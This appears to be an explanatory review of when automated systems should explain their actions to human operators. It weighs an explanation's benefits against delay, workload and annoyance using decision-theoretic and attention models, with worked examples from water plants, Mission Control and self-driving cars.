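# What it costs to explain an automated system to its human operator

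## What an explanation gives an operator and what it costs

An operator supervises an automated system and steps in when it fails or errs. In a water treatment plant, for example, an automated controller opens and closes the valves. When it closes the valve that feeds a tank, the operator has a few seconds to accept the closure or override it. The closure was right if the tank was about to overflow, but if the controller acted on a false reading from a broken sensor, the tank may run dry, and the operator should reopen the valve. A line of text on the screen giving the reason for the closure could be enough for the operator to decide, but reading it takes up some of those few seconds.

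Such a line is an explanation, meaning information about why a system did, does or recommends something. An explanation can help the operator understand a decision and override it when it is wrong, but it can also delay action or lead the operator into a bad judgement. Adepu, Li and colleagues (2022) studied this trade-off for plants of this kind in *Modeling and Analysis of Explanation for Secure Industrial Control Systems*, and hold that an explanation's overall value is therefore not always obvious. In an earlier paper, *Explanations for Human-on-the-loop*, the same group (Li, Adepu and colleagues, 2020) proposed describing every explanation by its content, effect and cost.

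The operator's work here is supervisory control, in which a machine acts or advises and a person monitors, approves or overrides it. A person *in the loop* has to act before the machine can go on, as when an automatic controller waits for approval to close a valve. A person *on the loop* watches and may override, as when the controller closes the valve at once and the operator can reopen it. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key Human-Autonomy Teaming Variables* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department's research group, treats supervisory control as another name for being on the loop. Yet in three of the five experiments it covers, people accepted or rejected a recommended plan, which is closer to being in the loop.

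An operator in the loop must approve an action before it starts, so time spent reading an explanation delays the action, whether it is right or wrong. An operator on the loop supervises an action that has already begun, so reading delays only the correction of a mistake, unless the designers make the controller pause to allow time for an objection.

A takeover is the moment a person resumes control from an automated system, on request or unprompted. *You just can't go around killing people*, a paper on explaining a software agent to a person who can suspend it, points out that the agent may go on acting badly or dangerously if there are no takeovers, and is of little use if there are too many. How much explanation a takeover allows depends on the time budget, which runs from the first sign of trouble to the last moment when action still helps. For drivers it can be a few seconds. *A quantitative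 model of takeover request time budget for conditionally automated driving* compared a fixed budget of seven seconds with budgets of six, five and four. The operator of a tank that takes half an hour to fill has far more time.

Much of what a machine displays or sounds gives the operator no reason, so it isn't an explanation. "Brake" is a command that names only the action. A buzzer is an alarm that signals trouble without identifying the cause or remedy. "Braking, pedestrian ahead" is a very short explanation because it includes a reason. In industrial plants, a missing reason can be a serious problem. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) note in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* that machine-learning detectors can flag an attack on a plant without identifying the sensor or actuator that the attacker manipulated, which makes it hard for operators to diagnose the cause.

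Explanations can also be long. Garlan (2021), in *Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making*, lists what a full one should cover: the goal, the chosen plan, its expected results, the reasonable alternatives, why the system rejected them, and what would change under different priorities. In one of Garlan's examples, a system chooses between two corridors. Corridor A takes two minutes and has a 0.05 probability of collision, while corridor B takes one minute and has a 0.2 probability. The system picks A because saving a minute is not worth the added risk. The full explanation is about seventy words long, which takes about eighteen seconds to read at a typical silent reading speed of about 240 words a minute. That is more than twice the longest of the drivers' time budgets above.

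Transparency is how much of its goals, reasoning and predictions a system shows its operator, and experimenters vary it by changing the display. Researchers use the term loosely. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, define it as a quality of the interface, while Bhaskara defines it as the operator's awareness of what the system does and intends. An experimenter can set the interface directly but has to measure awareness, because operators do not always read the display.

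### Benefits

An explanation can help the operator catch the system's errors. If the system closes a valve and gives "level sensor 2 at 98 per cent" as the reason, but sensor 1 on the same tank reads 40, the closure looks wrong. An explanation can also help the operator leave a correct action alone, which matters most when the action looks odd. Chen and colleagues classify both cases by the system's accuracy and the operator's response. The last column gives the matching terms from signal detection theory, which experimenters use for scoring.

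| System | Operator | Outcome | Scored as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts | Proper use | Hit |
| Right | Overrides | Disuse | Miss |
| Wrong | Overrides and corrects | Proper disuse | Correct rejection |
| Wrong | Accepts | Misuse | False alarm |
| Wrong | Overrides but corrects wrongly | Error | Error |

The hit rate is the share of correct advice that people accept, and the correct-rejection rate is the share of wrong advice that they turn down. Both have to be high. An explanation that only makes people more likely to accept any advice raises the hit rate and lowers the correct-rejection rate, so a rise in acceptance does not prove that the explanation helped. A rise in trust does not prove it either. Chen and colleagues stress that they do not expect trust to grow with transparency, since an operator who can see that a system is unreliable should trust it less.

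The third benefit, learning, comes later. Adepu and colleagues expect explanations to improve operators' knowledge of the system and therefore their ability to intervene. An operator who has read why the controller closes a valve at a certain level may not need an explanation the next time. Experiments that score one decision at a time capture little of this benefit, so they may understate the value of explanations. Learning also need not take up time during an emergency, because the operator can read the explanation afterwards.

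### Costs and how researchers measure them

Comprehension time is the time a person needs to read or hear an explanation and understand it well enough to act on it. Researchers often infer it by comparing response times with and without the explanation, but this shows only the net effect. If an explanation takes four seconds to read and saves four seconds of thinking, response time does not change. This may be part of why experiments have had conflicting results on whether explanations slow people down. Recording how long a person looks at the text measures reading time more directly, though a long look can mean either careful reading or confusion.

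Delayed action is a separate problem from reading time, because the seconds spent reading do harm only if the valve or the brake then moves too late. Four seconds of reading hardly matter while a tank fills over half an hour, but they leave a driver who has only four seconds to respond with no time to act.

Overload occurs when workload, the mental demand of a task relative to what the person can handle, is too high. Researchers measure workload by ratings, performance or bodily signals such as heart rate. *Cognitive Basis for Human Reliability Analysis*, a 2016 US Nuclear Regulatory Commission review of research on human error, explains that people can attend to only a limited amount of information at a time and fail to notice some of it when too much is meaningful. Chen and colleagues accordingly expect workload to rise with the amount of information on a display, though a system can offset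 part of the rise by doing calculations that the operator would otherwise have to do.

The most common workload rating is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that Sandra Hart developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. It has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. After the task, the person marks each scale on a line of 20 equal intervals, and researchers convert the mark to a number from 0 to 100. The person also picks, from each of the 15 possible pairs of scales, the one that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the person picked it, from 0 to 5. To get the overall score, researchers multiply each rating by its weight, add the products and divide by 15. An operator who rates temporal demand at 80 and picks it all five times adds about 27 points to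 an overall score of at most 100.

NASA calls the index the gold standard for subjective workload. The HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of questionnaires for research on human–robot interaction, is less favorable. It gives the scale five of the thirteen points on its checklist for sound questionnaire design and finds no reported test of reliability. A more practical limit for studies of explanations is that the score covers the whole task, including any emergency. Researchers can use it to assess an explanation only by comparing it with the scores of people who did the same task without one.

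Distraction can make operators miss things in their other work, so researchers measure it by adding a second task and counting missed events. In one experiment that Bhaskara reviews, people monitored the display of a robotic squad member while also looking for targets in the surroundings. Eye tracking also records where people looked and for how long. The NRC review notes that when something diverts their attention, skilled people in familiar conditions tend to make slips, which are actions other than the ones they planned.

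Researchers mostly measure annoyance with ratings. The NASA-TLX frustration scale combines it with other feelings. The HRI Scale Database gives the wording, which runs from "insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed" to secure and relaxed. A high rating could come from the emergency rather than the messages, so researchers who want to isolate annoyance have to ask about the explanations themselves. Annoyance is worth measuring separately because an annoyed operator may stop reading the messages or switch them off, and then lose their benefits.

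Finally, an explanation can leave the operator with worse judgement than no explanation would, because a plausible reason for a wrong closure makes the closure look right. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) cites several experiments in which greater transparency biased people towards agreeing with the system's advice. In one of them, people correctly rejected wrong advice less often. Detecting this effect requires trials in which the system is wrong, and a reliable system produces few of them. In the paper's own experiment, students chose between vehicles for a series of missions using a recommender that was right only 75 per cent of the time, partly to provide enough data for statistical analysis.

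### The stages of an emergency response

An explanation can take or save time, depending on what the operator is doing when it arrives. The NRC review divides an individual operator's work into noticing, understanding, deciding and acting, with teamwork alongside. It notes that these activities overlap and can lead back to earlier ones, so the sequence is a simplification, but it is useful for tracing where time is spent.

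When the valve closes, the operator first has to notice that it has. An alarm works well for this. Explanatory text adds little and can do harm by crowding the screen.

An explanation can help an operator most with understanding what has gone wrong. Without one, the operator has to work out the cause by checking the level readings and the pumps and perhaps sending a colleague to look at the tank. Reading a stated cause replaces that search, and shortens the response whenever reading takes less time than searching would have. Work on plant security aims to save this time. Communications of the ACM describes a system by Venugopalan and colleagues in which a second program analyses the cause of each anomaly the detector flags, so that operators can pinpoint the component at fault. But an experienced operator who recognises the situation at a glance has no search to skip, so reading the explanation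 only adds time.

The gain also depends on the stated cause being right. The NRC review relies on a theory that people understand events by fitting data into a *frame*, a mental structure that accounts for the data and guides the search for more. An explanation supplies a ready-made frame, which saves the operator some of that search. If the frame is wrong, the operator may look only at the readings it makes relevant and never check the sensor that would have exposed the fault.

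When an operator is deciding what to do, a forecast of what will happen if a valve stays closed saves them from working it out, while a list of rejected alternatives gives them more to read. The forecast saves less work where written procedures already specify the response, as they usually do in nuclear plants. Acting is often the shortest stage. Shutting down a reactor by hand, for example, generally takes one button press or one turn of a switch. An explanation can't speed up that action, but it can delay it if the operator is still paying attention to the explanation.

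### Three levels of transparency

Designers therefore need a way to choose which parts of an explanation to show. The most widely used scheme is the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT, from Chen and colleagues. It builds on the psychologist Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, which consists of perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what comes next. The levels of the model match those steps:

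- Level 1 covers the system's current state, goals and proposed actions: "Closing inlet valve to keep tank 3 below its limit."
- Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it takes into account: "Sensor 2 reads 96 per cent and rising; drain pump is off."
- Level 3 covers its projection of the outcome, with the likelihood of success and any uncertainty: "Level should peak at 97 per cent; some doubt about the inflow rate."

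Experiments apply the levels inconsistently, and Bhaskara found that the amount of information provided at a given degree of transparency varied from study to study. Some researchers add uncertainty as a separate level, and in one series the "high" condition added only the time at which the system had received its report. Operators in two studies of "high" transparency may therefore have seen quite different information.

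In Endsley's account, each step of awareness rests on the one before it. Chen and colleagues do not require that of transparency, and suggest that under time pressure an operator may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome (levels 1 and 3), without the reasoning (level 2). At the valve, an operator who trusts the controller can quickly read and accept "Closing inlet valve; overflow in 40 seconds otherwise." An operator who doubts it has nothing to check the proposal against, because the message omits the reading from the broken sensor, which belongs to level 2.

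## Models that set the value of an explanation against its price

A designer could add the broken sensor's reading to the operator's screen or leave it out. Decision theorists value such an item by how much it improves the decision. Horvitz and Barry (1995), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, applied this idea to the screens at NASA's Mission Control Center in Houston and subtracted an amount for the time people take to read them.

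The engineers there monitored the Space Shuttle's thrusters. If something went wrong during a critical burn (a planned firing of the engines), they had to continue the burn, halt it or redirect fuel to other engines. Continuing with a real fault could destroy the Shuttle, while halting too early could force the crew to ditch in the ocean. The computer already held every sensor reading, so showing one more required almost no extra equipment, but it took people's time and attention. Horvitz and Barry cite experiments in which people worked more slowly as the amount of information grew, and one in which people in distracting surroundings could not reason about more than two concepts at once.

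### The value of showing one more item

The calculation needs a probability for each possible state of the system and a utility, which is a number for how good an outcome is. Horvitz and Barry write the utility as u(A, H, t), where A is the action, H is the true state of the system and t is the delay before the action. The expected utility of an action is the average of its utilities over the possible states, weighted by their probabilities:

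EU(A, t) = Σ p(H | E) · u(A, H, t)

Here E is the evidence, p(H | E) is the probability of state H given E, and Σ is the sum over all states.

Their first measure, the expected value of revealed information, assumes an ideal reader who always picks the action with the highest expected utility. The computer finds the best action given only what is already on the screen, then the best action given the new item as well. It scores both actions using all the evidence it has, including readings the engineer has not seen. The value of the new item is the difference between the two scores.

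Suppose a pressure sensor reads low during a burn. Either the propellant supply is failing and the engineer should halt the burn, or the sensor is broken and the engineer should continue. The numbers here are invented. The right action is worth 100 and the wrong one 0. Given only the low reading, the probability of a broken sensor is 0.2, so the best action is to halt. A trend line that rises and falls in a regular wave, which is typical of a failing sensor, would raise the probability to 0.7, and the best action would then be to continue. Given all the data in the computer, the probability is 0.9, so halting is worth 10 and continuing is worth 90. Showing the trend line is therefore worth 80, because it switches the engineer from halting to continuing.

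Delay reduces this value. Suppose the right action loses two points every second, and the engineer needs three seconds to read the original display but eight with the trend line. Continuing after eight seconds is worth 0.9 × 84 = 75.6, and halting after three is worth 0.1 × 94 = 9.4. The net value of the trend line is 66.2.

An item that doesn't change what an ideal reader does has no value to that reader, and the delay from showing it makes its net value negative. If there was a 0.9 probability that the propellant supply was failing, and the trend line only confirmed this, showing the line would delay the halt by five seconds and lose 0.9 × 10 = 9 points. The value can be negative even without a delay, because a true reading can mislead someone who lacks the rest of the evidence. An engineer who continued the burn after seeing a wavy trend line, when the other data pointed to a real failure,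 would have done better without seeing the line.

Real operators sometimes hesitate or choose badly, so a reading that only confirms the right action can still help them. Horvitz and Barry's second measure, the expected value of displayed information, accounts for this by replacing the ideal reader's choice with the probability that the operator takes each action, with and without the new item. If engineers correctly halt the burn 70 per cent of the time, and a confirming reading raises that to 90 per cent, the reading has value.

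Those probabilities are hard to obtain. Horvitz and Barry asked expert trainers to start from the full model of how engine faults produce sensor readings and delete the distinctions that trainees had not yet learned. The reduced model predicted what a trainee would believe. To predict actions from those beliefs, they needed a further assumption, such as that operators are more likely to take an action the better it looks to them. Because this takes so much work, they preferred the ideal-reader measure for live monitoring, where only experts made decisions, and expected the second measure to be useful in training.

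Choosing several items at once is also difficult because twenty optional readings can form more than a million displays, and a thorough search would have to evaluate each one. Horvitz and Barry suggest testing readings one at a time, or in ready-made groups that a designer adds to a fixed core display. Testing them one at a time is quick, but it can miss two readings that are informative only together, such as two level sensors that disagree.

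A version of their system, Vista-II, went into service at Mission Control in 1993. It ranked possible faults by probability and possible actions by expected utility. A later prototype added the value measures and used them to highlight important readings in colour. Horvitz and Barry report that experts and trainees were enthusiastic, but they give no measurements of how fast or well people decided. They looked to future research in cognitive psychology for estimates of the burden of reading a display.

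### A rule for a single explanation

When there is one explanation to consider, and the operator's decision is simply right or wrong, the comparison shrinks to a short rule. Explain only if

(q₁ − q₀) · V > c · t + a

The symbols have these meanings:

- q₀ is the chance of a right decision without the explanation, and q₁ is the chance with it.
- V is the value of a right decision compared with a wrong one.
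- t is the comprehension time in seconds.
- c is the cost of each second of delay.
- a is a fixed cost for the annoyance of receiving the explanation.

The left side is the benefit, and the right side is the explanation cost, the amount a model subtracts from utility when the system explains.

Suppose an explanation raises the chance of a right decision from 0.7 to 0.9. If a right decision is worth 100, the explanation's benefit is 20. The operator needs 8 seconds to understand it, and annoyance adds a cost of 2. If each second costs 1, the total cost is 10 and the explanation is worth giving. If each second costs 3, the total is 26 and the operator is better off without it. The break-even point is 2.25 per second, since 8 × 2.25 + 2 = 20.

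The same explanation is worth less to a better operator. Someone who would decide correctly 85 per cent of the time without it gains only 5 percentage points by reaching 90 per cent, so the explanation is not worth giving even at a cost of 1 per second.

When an explanation states a cause that the operator would otherwise have to search for, t should include only the added delay. If the operator spends eight seconds reading but saves five seconds of checking gauges, t is three seconds. At 3 per second, the explanation cost is then 11, well below the benefit of 20.

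Experimenters can measure the gain from q₀ to q₁. Garlan reports a study in which people saw a robot's planned route through a building, along with its expected results, and judged whether it was the best route for a given set of priorities among travel time, safety and intrusiveness. A group of 49 also read about an alternative that the robot had rejected and why, while 50 others did not. According to Garlan's slides, the first group was 3.8 times more likely to be correct, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.03 to 7.12. This figure comes from a logistic regression, so it is a ratio of odds rather than of probabilities. Multiplying the odds by 3.8 would raise a 0.7 chance of being correct (odds of 7 to 3) to 0.90.

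That happens to match the worked example. The ends of the confidence interval give 0.83 and 0.94, which put the break-even cost between 1.3 and 2.8 per second. So even with a measured benefit, the rule would leave the right choice uncertain across a wide range of costs. Garlan's slides give no reading times, and judging a route on a map is calmer than dealing with an emergency.

### Deadlines

A constant cost per second can't represent a hard deadline. Suppose the operator has to finish acting within 12 seconds and the action takes 6. Reading the explanation takes 8 seconds, so an operator who reads it first finishes after 14 seconds, which is too late. At a cost of 1 per second, the rule still gives the explanation a net benefit of 10. In fact the explanation reduces the expected value of the decision from 70 to zero, and it would do so even if it made every operator choose correctly.

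Raising c doesn't fix the rule. When c is 3 per second, the rule rejects any explanation that takes longer than six seconds to read. That limit matches the time available only by coincidence. If a right decision were worth 1,000 instead of 100, the same c would allow 66 seconds of reading.

Horvitz and Barry's utility function avoids this problem because it can change with delay in any way. In this example, it would stay at 100 for a correct decision made within six seconds and drop to zero after that.

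Average reading time is also an unsafe guide near a deadline. Suppose that four operators in five understand a shorter message in 4 seconds and the fifth needs 9. The average of 5 seconds meets the deadline, but one operator in five misses it. Explaining is then worth 0.8 × 90 = 72, less 2 for annoyance, which gives 70, the same as not explaining. Horvitz and Barry point out that their measure can include uncertainty about reading time, and a designer would need that version when operators have little time to spare.

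If a message can't be made short enough, the system could give it at another time. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026), a survey of systems that explain their behaviour while running, counts slightly delayed, "post-action" explanations as still useful because they can inform later decisions. The system could also prepare the operator beforehand, as Li, Cámara and colleagues (2021) studied in *Hey! Preparing Humans to do Tasks in Self-adaptive Systems*. Advance notice lets the operator take in the context of a task before it begins. Other models time the message according to where the operator's attention is.

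### Content, effect and cost

The models so far cover only whether to accept or reject a single explanation. Li and colleagues, in their paper on human-on-the-loop systems, and later Adepu and colleagues, also consider which kind of explanation to give. In their framework, an explanation's content is the information in it, its effect is what that information does for the operator, and its cost includes delay and the risk of a bad judgement.

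The group chooses among explanations by probabilistic model checking, which both papers apply to an industrial control system that adapts its own behaviour. An engineer describes the possible states of the plant, the actions available and the probability of each result. A program then works through the sequences of events that the description allows and calculates the expected utility of each response, with or without an explanation. The value of an explanation therefore depends on the state of the plant when the operator receives it.

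The designer might have three messages to choose from at the valve. The table below gives invented figures for each. As before, the operator has a 0.7 chance of a right decision without an explanation, a right decision is worth 100, and annoyance is set at 2.

| Message | Chance of a right decision | Reading time | Net value at 0.2 per second | Net value at 1 per second | Net value at 3 per second |
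|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading of sensor 2 | 0.82 | 2 s | 9.6 | 8 | 4 |
| Readings of both sensors and the pump | 0.90 | 8 s | 16.4 | 10 | −6 |
| Full account with rejected alternatives | 0.93 | 18 s | 17.4 | 3 | −33 |

The full account is the best choice while a large tank fills slowly, and the worst when each second of delay carries a high penalty. At a penalty of 3 per second, only the single reading is worth showing. An experiment that finds no benefit from a long explanation in an emergency may therefore be weak evidence about whether a short one would help.

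The risk of bad judgement is harder to include. Suppose the controller is right 95 per cent of the time. An explanation raises the share of right closures that operators accept from 0.90 to 0.98, but lowers the share of wrong closures that they override from 0.70 to 0.50. The overall chance of a right decision rises from 0.89 to about 0.96. But if overriding a right closure causes a loss of 100, and accepting a wrong one causes a loss of 1,000 because the tank runs dry, the expected loss per closure rises from 24.5 to 26.9. A designer who looked only at the overall chance of a right decision would show the explanation despite the higher expected loss. The rule needs separate values for the two kinds of mistake whenever their consequences differ this much.

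### A model of the operator

An operator's chance of success also depends on factors unrelated to the message, such as training and stress. Cámara, Moreno and Garlan (2015), in *Reasoning about Human Participation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, built these into a model for deciding when software should ask a person to do a job it could do itself. They drew on earlier security work that describes a person by opportunity, willingness and capability.

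Opportunity is whether the operator can do the job at all, which in the example means being on site and not busy. Willingness covers temporary conditions and falls in a straight line from 1 at no stress to 0 at the maximum stress level of 10. Capability covers lasting attributes and depends on a training level between 0 and 1. Operators above 0.8 get a capability of 1, those below 0.4 get a third of their training level, and the rest get the training level itself. The chance of success is willingness multiplied by capability, so an operator with a training level of 0.6 and a stress level of 2 succeeds with a probability of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

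The example is a network that collects data from sensors at renewable energy plants. When new devices join, the network may need another processor node to handle them. Software can add one and gain 80 data requests per second. An operator can rearrange the existing devices as well and gain 150, but this takes longer and may fail. The strategy allows 50 seconds for the operator's attempt and 10 seconds for the automatic one, which serves as a fallback. The system gains utility at each step, weighted 0.8 for performance and 0.2 for using fewer nodes.

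Cámara and colleagues treat this as a stochastic game, in which players take turns and chance affects the result of each move. The system and the operator together are one player, which tries to maximize total utility, and the environment is an opponent that tries to minimize it. The model checker finds the total that the system can guarantee whatever the environment does. This cautious standard makes sense for a system under attack. In the published example, though, the environment only advances the clock, so the game amounts to a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice in which each action has a cost and leads to the next state with known probabilities.

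Cámara and colleagues compared the automatic method with asking the operator, over a grid of training and stress levels. Over a run of 200 time steps, the automatic method earns 112.75, while asking a fully trained operator with no stress brings the total above 140. Asking the operator is better in about 45 per cent of cases. If the system always picks the better method, it averages 118.17.

The reported average improvement over the automatic method is 8.93, or nearly 8 per cent, but the formula used measures the gap between the better and the worse method in each case. The gain is 5.42, or 4.8 per cent, over using the automatic method every time, and about 3 per cent over always asking the operator, which averages 114.66.

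The boundary between the two methods also depends on the formulas the researchers chose. The system never picks an operator with a training level below 0.4, however calm, largely because of the capability formula. At a training level of 0.4, capability is also 0.4, but just below that level it drops to about 0.13. Cámara and colleagues give no measurements of real operators to support this drop, and they left experiments with people for future work.

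### Explaining as one action among several

A model of this kind can represent an explanation as improving the operator's chance of success. *Reasoning about When to Provide Explanation for Human-in-the-loop Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Cámara and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a news website facing a possible denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker sends so many requests that ordinary readers can't get through. The site can adapt by itself or involve an operator. As part of its response, it can explain what it is doing, and a planning tool determines when an explanation would raise overall utility.

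According to *Explainable Human-in-the-loop Dynamic Data-Driven Digital Twins* (2022), a paper on software replicas of running systems, this approach assumes that an explanation makes people more likely to succeed at a task but slows them down while they take it in.

The result depends on how long the attack would otherwise last. Suppose the site earns 1 point per second when it works normally and 0.4 under attack. Without an explanation, the operator acts at once and stops the attack with probability 0.6. With one, the operator acts after 8 seconds and succeeds with probability 0.8. If the attack would otherwise last 100 seconds, the site earns about 84 points on average with an explanation and 76 without one. If it would last only 20 seconds, the site earns 13.8 with an explanation and 15.2 without one. The two averages are equal for an attack that would last 32 seconds.

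This example improves on the simple rule because nobody had to choose a value for c. The penalty for delay follows from what the site loses each second during the attack, which engineers can often measure. But the 8 seconds and the rise from 0.6 to 0.8 are still assumptions about people, and the break-even point depends on them. If the explanation took 16 seconds instead of 8, the attack would have to last more than 64 seconds for the explanation to be worthwhile.

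In *A Probabilistic Model for Personality Trait Focused Explainability*, the right amount of explanation also depends on the operator's personality traits. The paper illustrates this with a computer game called Grid. A plant could let operators set the level of detail themselves, since giving every new operator a personality test would be impractical.

Running the calculation during an attack would take time as well. The paper on digital twins suggests that engineers do it in advance, by dividing the system's possible conditions into a limited number of states and working out how much explanation each one requires. During operation, the software only has to recognise the current state and look up the answer.

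### Pricing an explanation by its length

Researchers who work on robot planning have used a simpler price. MEGA, a planning algorithm by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, is for a robot whose human supervisor has an incomplete or outdated picture of the task. An explanation corrects facts in that picture, and its price is the number of facts. MEGA looks for the plan and explanation that together give the lowest total of

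length of the explanation + α × remaining oddness of the plan

After the supervisor hears the explanation, the plan's oddness is how much more it appears to cost than the best plan the supervisor can think of. The weight α determines how much explanation is worth giving to make a plan look sensible.

A robot might take a nine-minute detour because rubble blocks a passage. On the supervisor's map, the passage is open and the trip takes five minutes, so the detour looks four minutes too long. Mentioning the rubble removes the whole gap with one fact. MEGA would include this explanation if 4α > 1, or α > 0.25. If the supervisor needed two facts to make sense of the detour, α would have to be above 0.5. The algorithm can also choose a different plan that the supervisor already expects, so that there is less to explain.

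Length is a convenient measure because a program can count it without knowing how fast the operator reads. The MEGA paper acknowledges that it leaves out the burden on the operator. "The passage is blocked" and "the battery drains faster on slopes when the arm is extended" each count as one fact, but the second takes longer to understand and to connect with the robot's route. An explanation's length is also the same in an emergency as on a quiet afternoon. MEGA is therefore better suited to choosing the shorter of two explanations than to deciding whether the operator has time for either.

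Counting missing facts requires knowing which facts the person lacks. A robot that is wrong about what its supervisor knows may explain facts the supervisor already has and leave out the one they need. In *Model Reconciliation via Cost-Optimal Explanations in Probabilistic Logic Programming*, Tang, Vasileiou and colleagues observe that most existing methods treat the person's knowledge as certain, and they propose a version that works with probabilities.

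### Adding up delay, effort and annoyance

The explain-or-not rule measures different kinds of loss on a single scale. In the worked example, eight seconds of delay, at a cost of 1 per second, is as bad as the annoyance of four messages. Effort has no term of its own, so a designer has to include it in the cost per second or in the annoyance. It is far from obvious that either the operator or the plant's owner would accept these trade-offs. The operator bears the effort and the annoyance, while much of the benefit of a right decision goes to the owner and the public.

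Garlan's group has worked on how people could agree on such weights. In the method Garlan presents, each person compares the goals in pairs, and software checks whether the answers are consistent and whether people agree. When people disagree, it suggests compromises, for example that a user who strongly favours speed should give safety a little more importance. SoS-VO's *Spotlight on Lablet Research #37*, a summary of the group's project, describes a study in which 14 people thought aloud while trying the approach. The participants found the help with conflicts very useful. A different group could agree on different weights and so get a different answer about when to explain.

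A weighted sum also lets a large enough gain on one measure make up for any loss on another. One example in Garlan's slides gives travel time a weight of 0.8, safety 0.1 and intrusiveness 0.1. If each scale runs from 0 to 1, an improvement of just over 0.125 in travel time outweighs a drop from the safest possible plan to the least safe one. Designers can prevent this with hard constraints, which SoS-VO describes as requirements the system should not violate. A deadline is a natural choice, since the system can rule out any explanation that would make the operator too late before it computes the sums for the rest.

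Constraints don't help with costs that affect each other. An operator may barely notice a message that appears once a shift but find it infuriating the tenth time in an hour. A fixed annoyance cost of 2 per message leaves out this increase and the benefit lost if the operator switches the messages off. To include both effects, a model would have to cover many decisions and let each message change the chance that the operator reads the next.

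Modellers can reply that a rough estimate of the cost is good enough if it shows where the decision changes. In the worked example, explaining is worthwhile whenever 8c + a is less than 20. A designer who is confident that the cost per second, c, is at most 1 doesn't have to settle whether the annoyance, a, is 2 or 10, because it would have to exceed 12 to change the answer. The grid of training and stress levels in Cámara and colleagues' paper similarly shows how far an operator is from the point where the system should stop asking for help, at least if the formulas are roughly right.

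Horvitz and Barry also describe ways to use their measures without quantifying the burden of reading. A display could show the smallest set of readings that still leads an ideal reader to the best action, or add a reading whenever it would change that action. Neither method requires anyone to weigh delay against irritation, but an operator with very little time might still get too much to read.

The reply works best when the estimated cost is clearly above or below the benefit. If a designer knows only that operators take between 4 and 16 seconds to understand a message, and each second adds 1.5 to the explanation cost, the total in the worked example is between 8 and 26. The benefit of 20 falls inside that range, so the designer would need to measure comprehension time before deciding.

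## Models of when to explain, and a first test of one

People who see a machine do something odd and get no explanation tend to look for one themselves, which takes effort. The explain-or-not rule leaves out this effort. Bairy and Fränzle (2024), in *Efficiently Explained*, built a model that includes the effort of both searching and listening, and used it to work out the best second at which to give an explanation.

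In their example, a self-driving car plans to turn left at a junction and has a green light, but stops to let an emergency vehicle pass. If the car explains the stop before its passengers know a junction is coming, the message may mean nothing to them, and the effort of listening is wasted. If it explains even slightly too late, they are already scanning the road for a reason.

Passengers can't override the car, so the model assigns no value to a correct decision and only minimises mental workload. An operator who might have to take over would also need time to decide and act, so would probably need the explanation earlier.

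### The SEEV model of attention

To predict when passengers will start looking for a reason, Bairy and Fränzle use the SEEV model, which Wickens and colleagues developed in 2001 to predict where pilots look in a cockpit. Other researchers later adapted it for drivers. Its name comes from four properties of a place or item that a person might attend to:

- Salience (S) is how much it stands out. A flashing blue light has high salience.
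- Effort (Ef) is how hard it is to look there, for example because the person has to turn around.
- Expectancy (Ex) is how often new information appears there, and so how soon the person expects some.
- Value (V) is what the person stands to gain from the information, or to lose by missing it.

Bairy and Fränzle combine them as

P(A) = S − Ef + Ex · V

where P(A) is the probability that the person attends to the item. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), a survey, describes the output as the percentage of time a person spends looking at each area.

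Researchers don't all use the same formula. The *DECISIVE Test Methods Handbook* (2022), a guide to testing small drones indoors and underground, gives each property its own weight and adds expectancy and value instead of multiplying them. When the two are added, a place where something is always happening attracts attention even if nothing there matters to the person, which isn't the case when they are multiplied.

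In the green-light example, this difference disappears. The scene is short and has only one area of interest, so Bairy and Fränzle hold salience, effort and value constant. The formula becomes P(A) = Ex · V + c, where c is a constant and only expectancy changes, rising by a fixed amount each second. As an invented example, if V were 1, c were 0.1 and expectancy rose from zero by 0.1 a second, the chance that a passenger looks around would be 0.1 at the start and 0.6 after five seconds.

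SEEV predicts where people look but doesn't predict their mental workload. To connect the two, Bairy and Fränzle rely on Kantowitz's earlier conclusion that even simple models of attention are good enough to predict workload.

### A choice every second

The timing model is a Markov decision process with steps of one second. It starts a set number of seconds before the event, called t_max, and in each second the car either explains or waits. If it waits, chance decides whether the passenger looks around, with the probability that SEEV gives. An explanation may also become unnecessary, because the passenger has worked out the reason or the situation has resolved itself. Each outcome adds to the passenger's workload:

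| What happens in the second | Added workload |
|---|---|
| The car waits and the passenger looks for a reason | 0.4 |
| The car waits and the passenger does not look | 0.2 |
| The car explains | 0.3 |
| The car has already explained | 0.1 |
| No explanation is needed | 0 |

A program finds the best plan by working backward from the event. It calculates the lower-cost choice for the last second, uses that result to judge the second before, and continues to the start. Explaining has a cost of 0.3, plus 0.1 for every second left until the event. Waiting has a cost of 0.2 or 0.4, plus the lowest possible cost of the remaining time. A passenger who has just looked around has fresh information, so expectancy returns to its starting level.

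Suppose, for simplicity, that the passenger has an even chance of looking around in every second and that an explanation is always needed. Waiting then costs an average of 0.3 a second. With one second left, explaining costs 0.4, so the car should stay silent. With two seconds left, explaining costs 0.5 and staying silent costs 0.6, so it should explain. With three seconds left, explaining at once costs 0.6, while waiting a second and then explaining costs 0.8. The same is true at every earlier second, so the car should explain immediately whenever the event is at least two seconds away.

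Bairy and Fränzle's own results are different. The table gives their best times and minimum workloads, with two columns calculated from them.

| Seconds until the event (t_max) | Best time to explain, in seconds from now (t_expl) | Seconds before the event | Reported minimum workload | 0.3 + 0.1 × (t_max − t_expl) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
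| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
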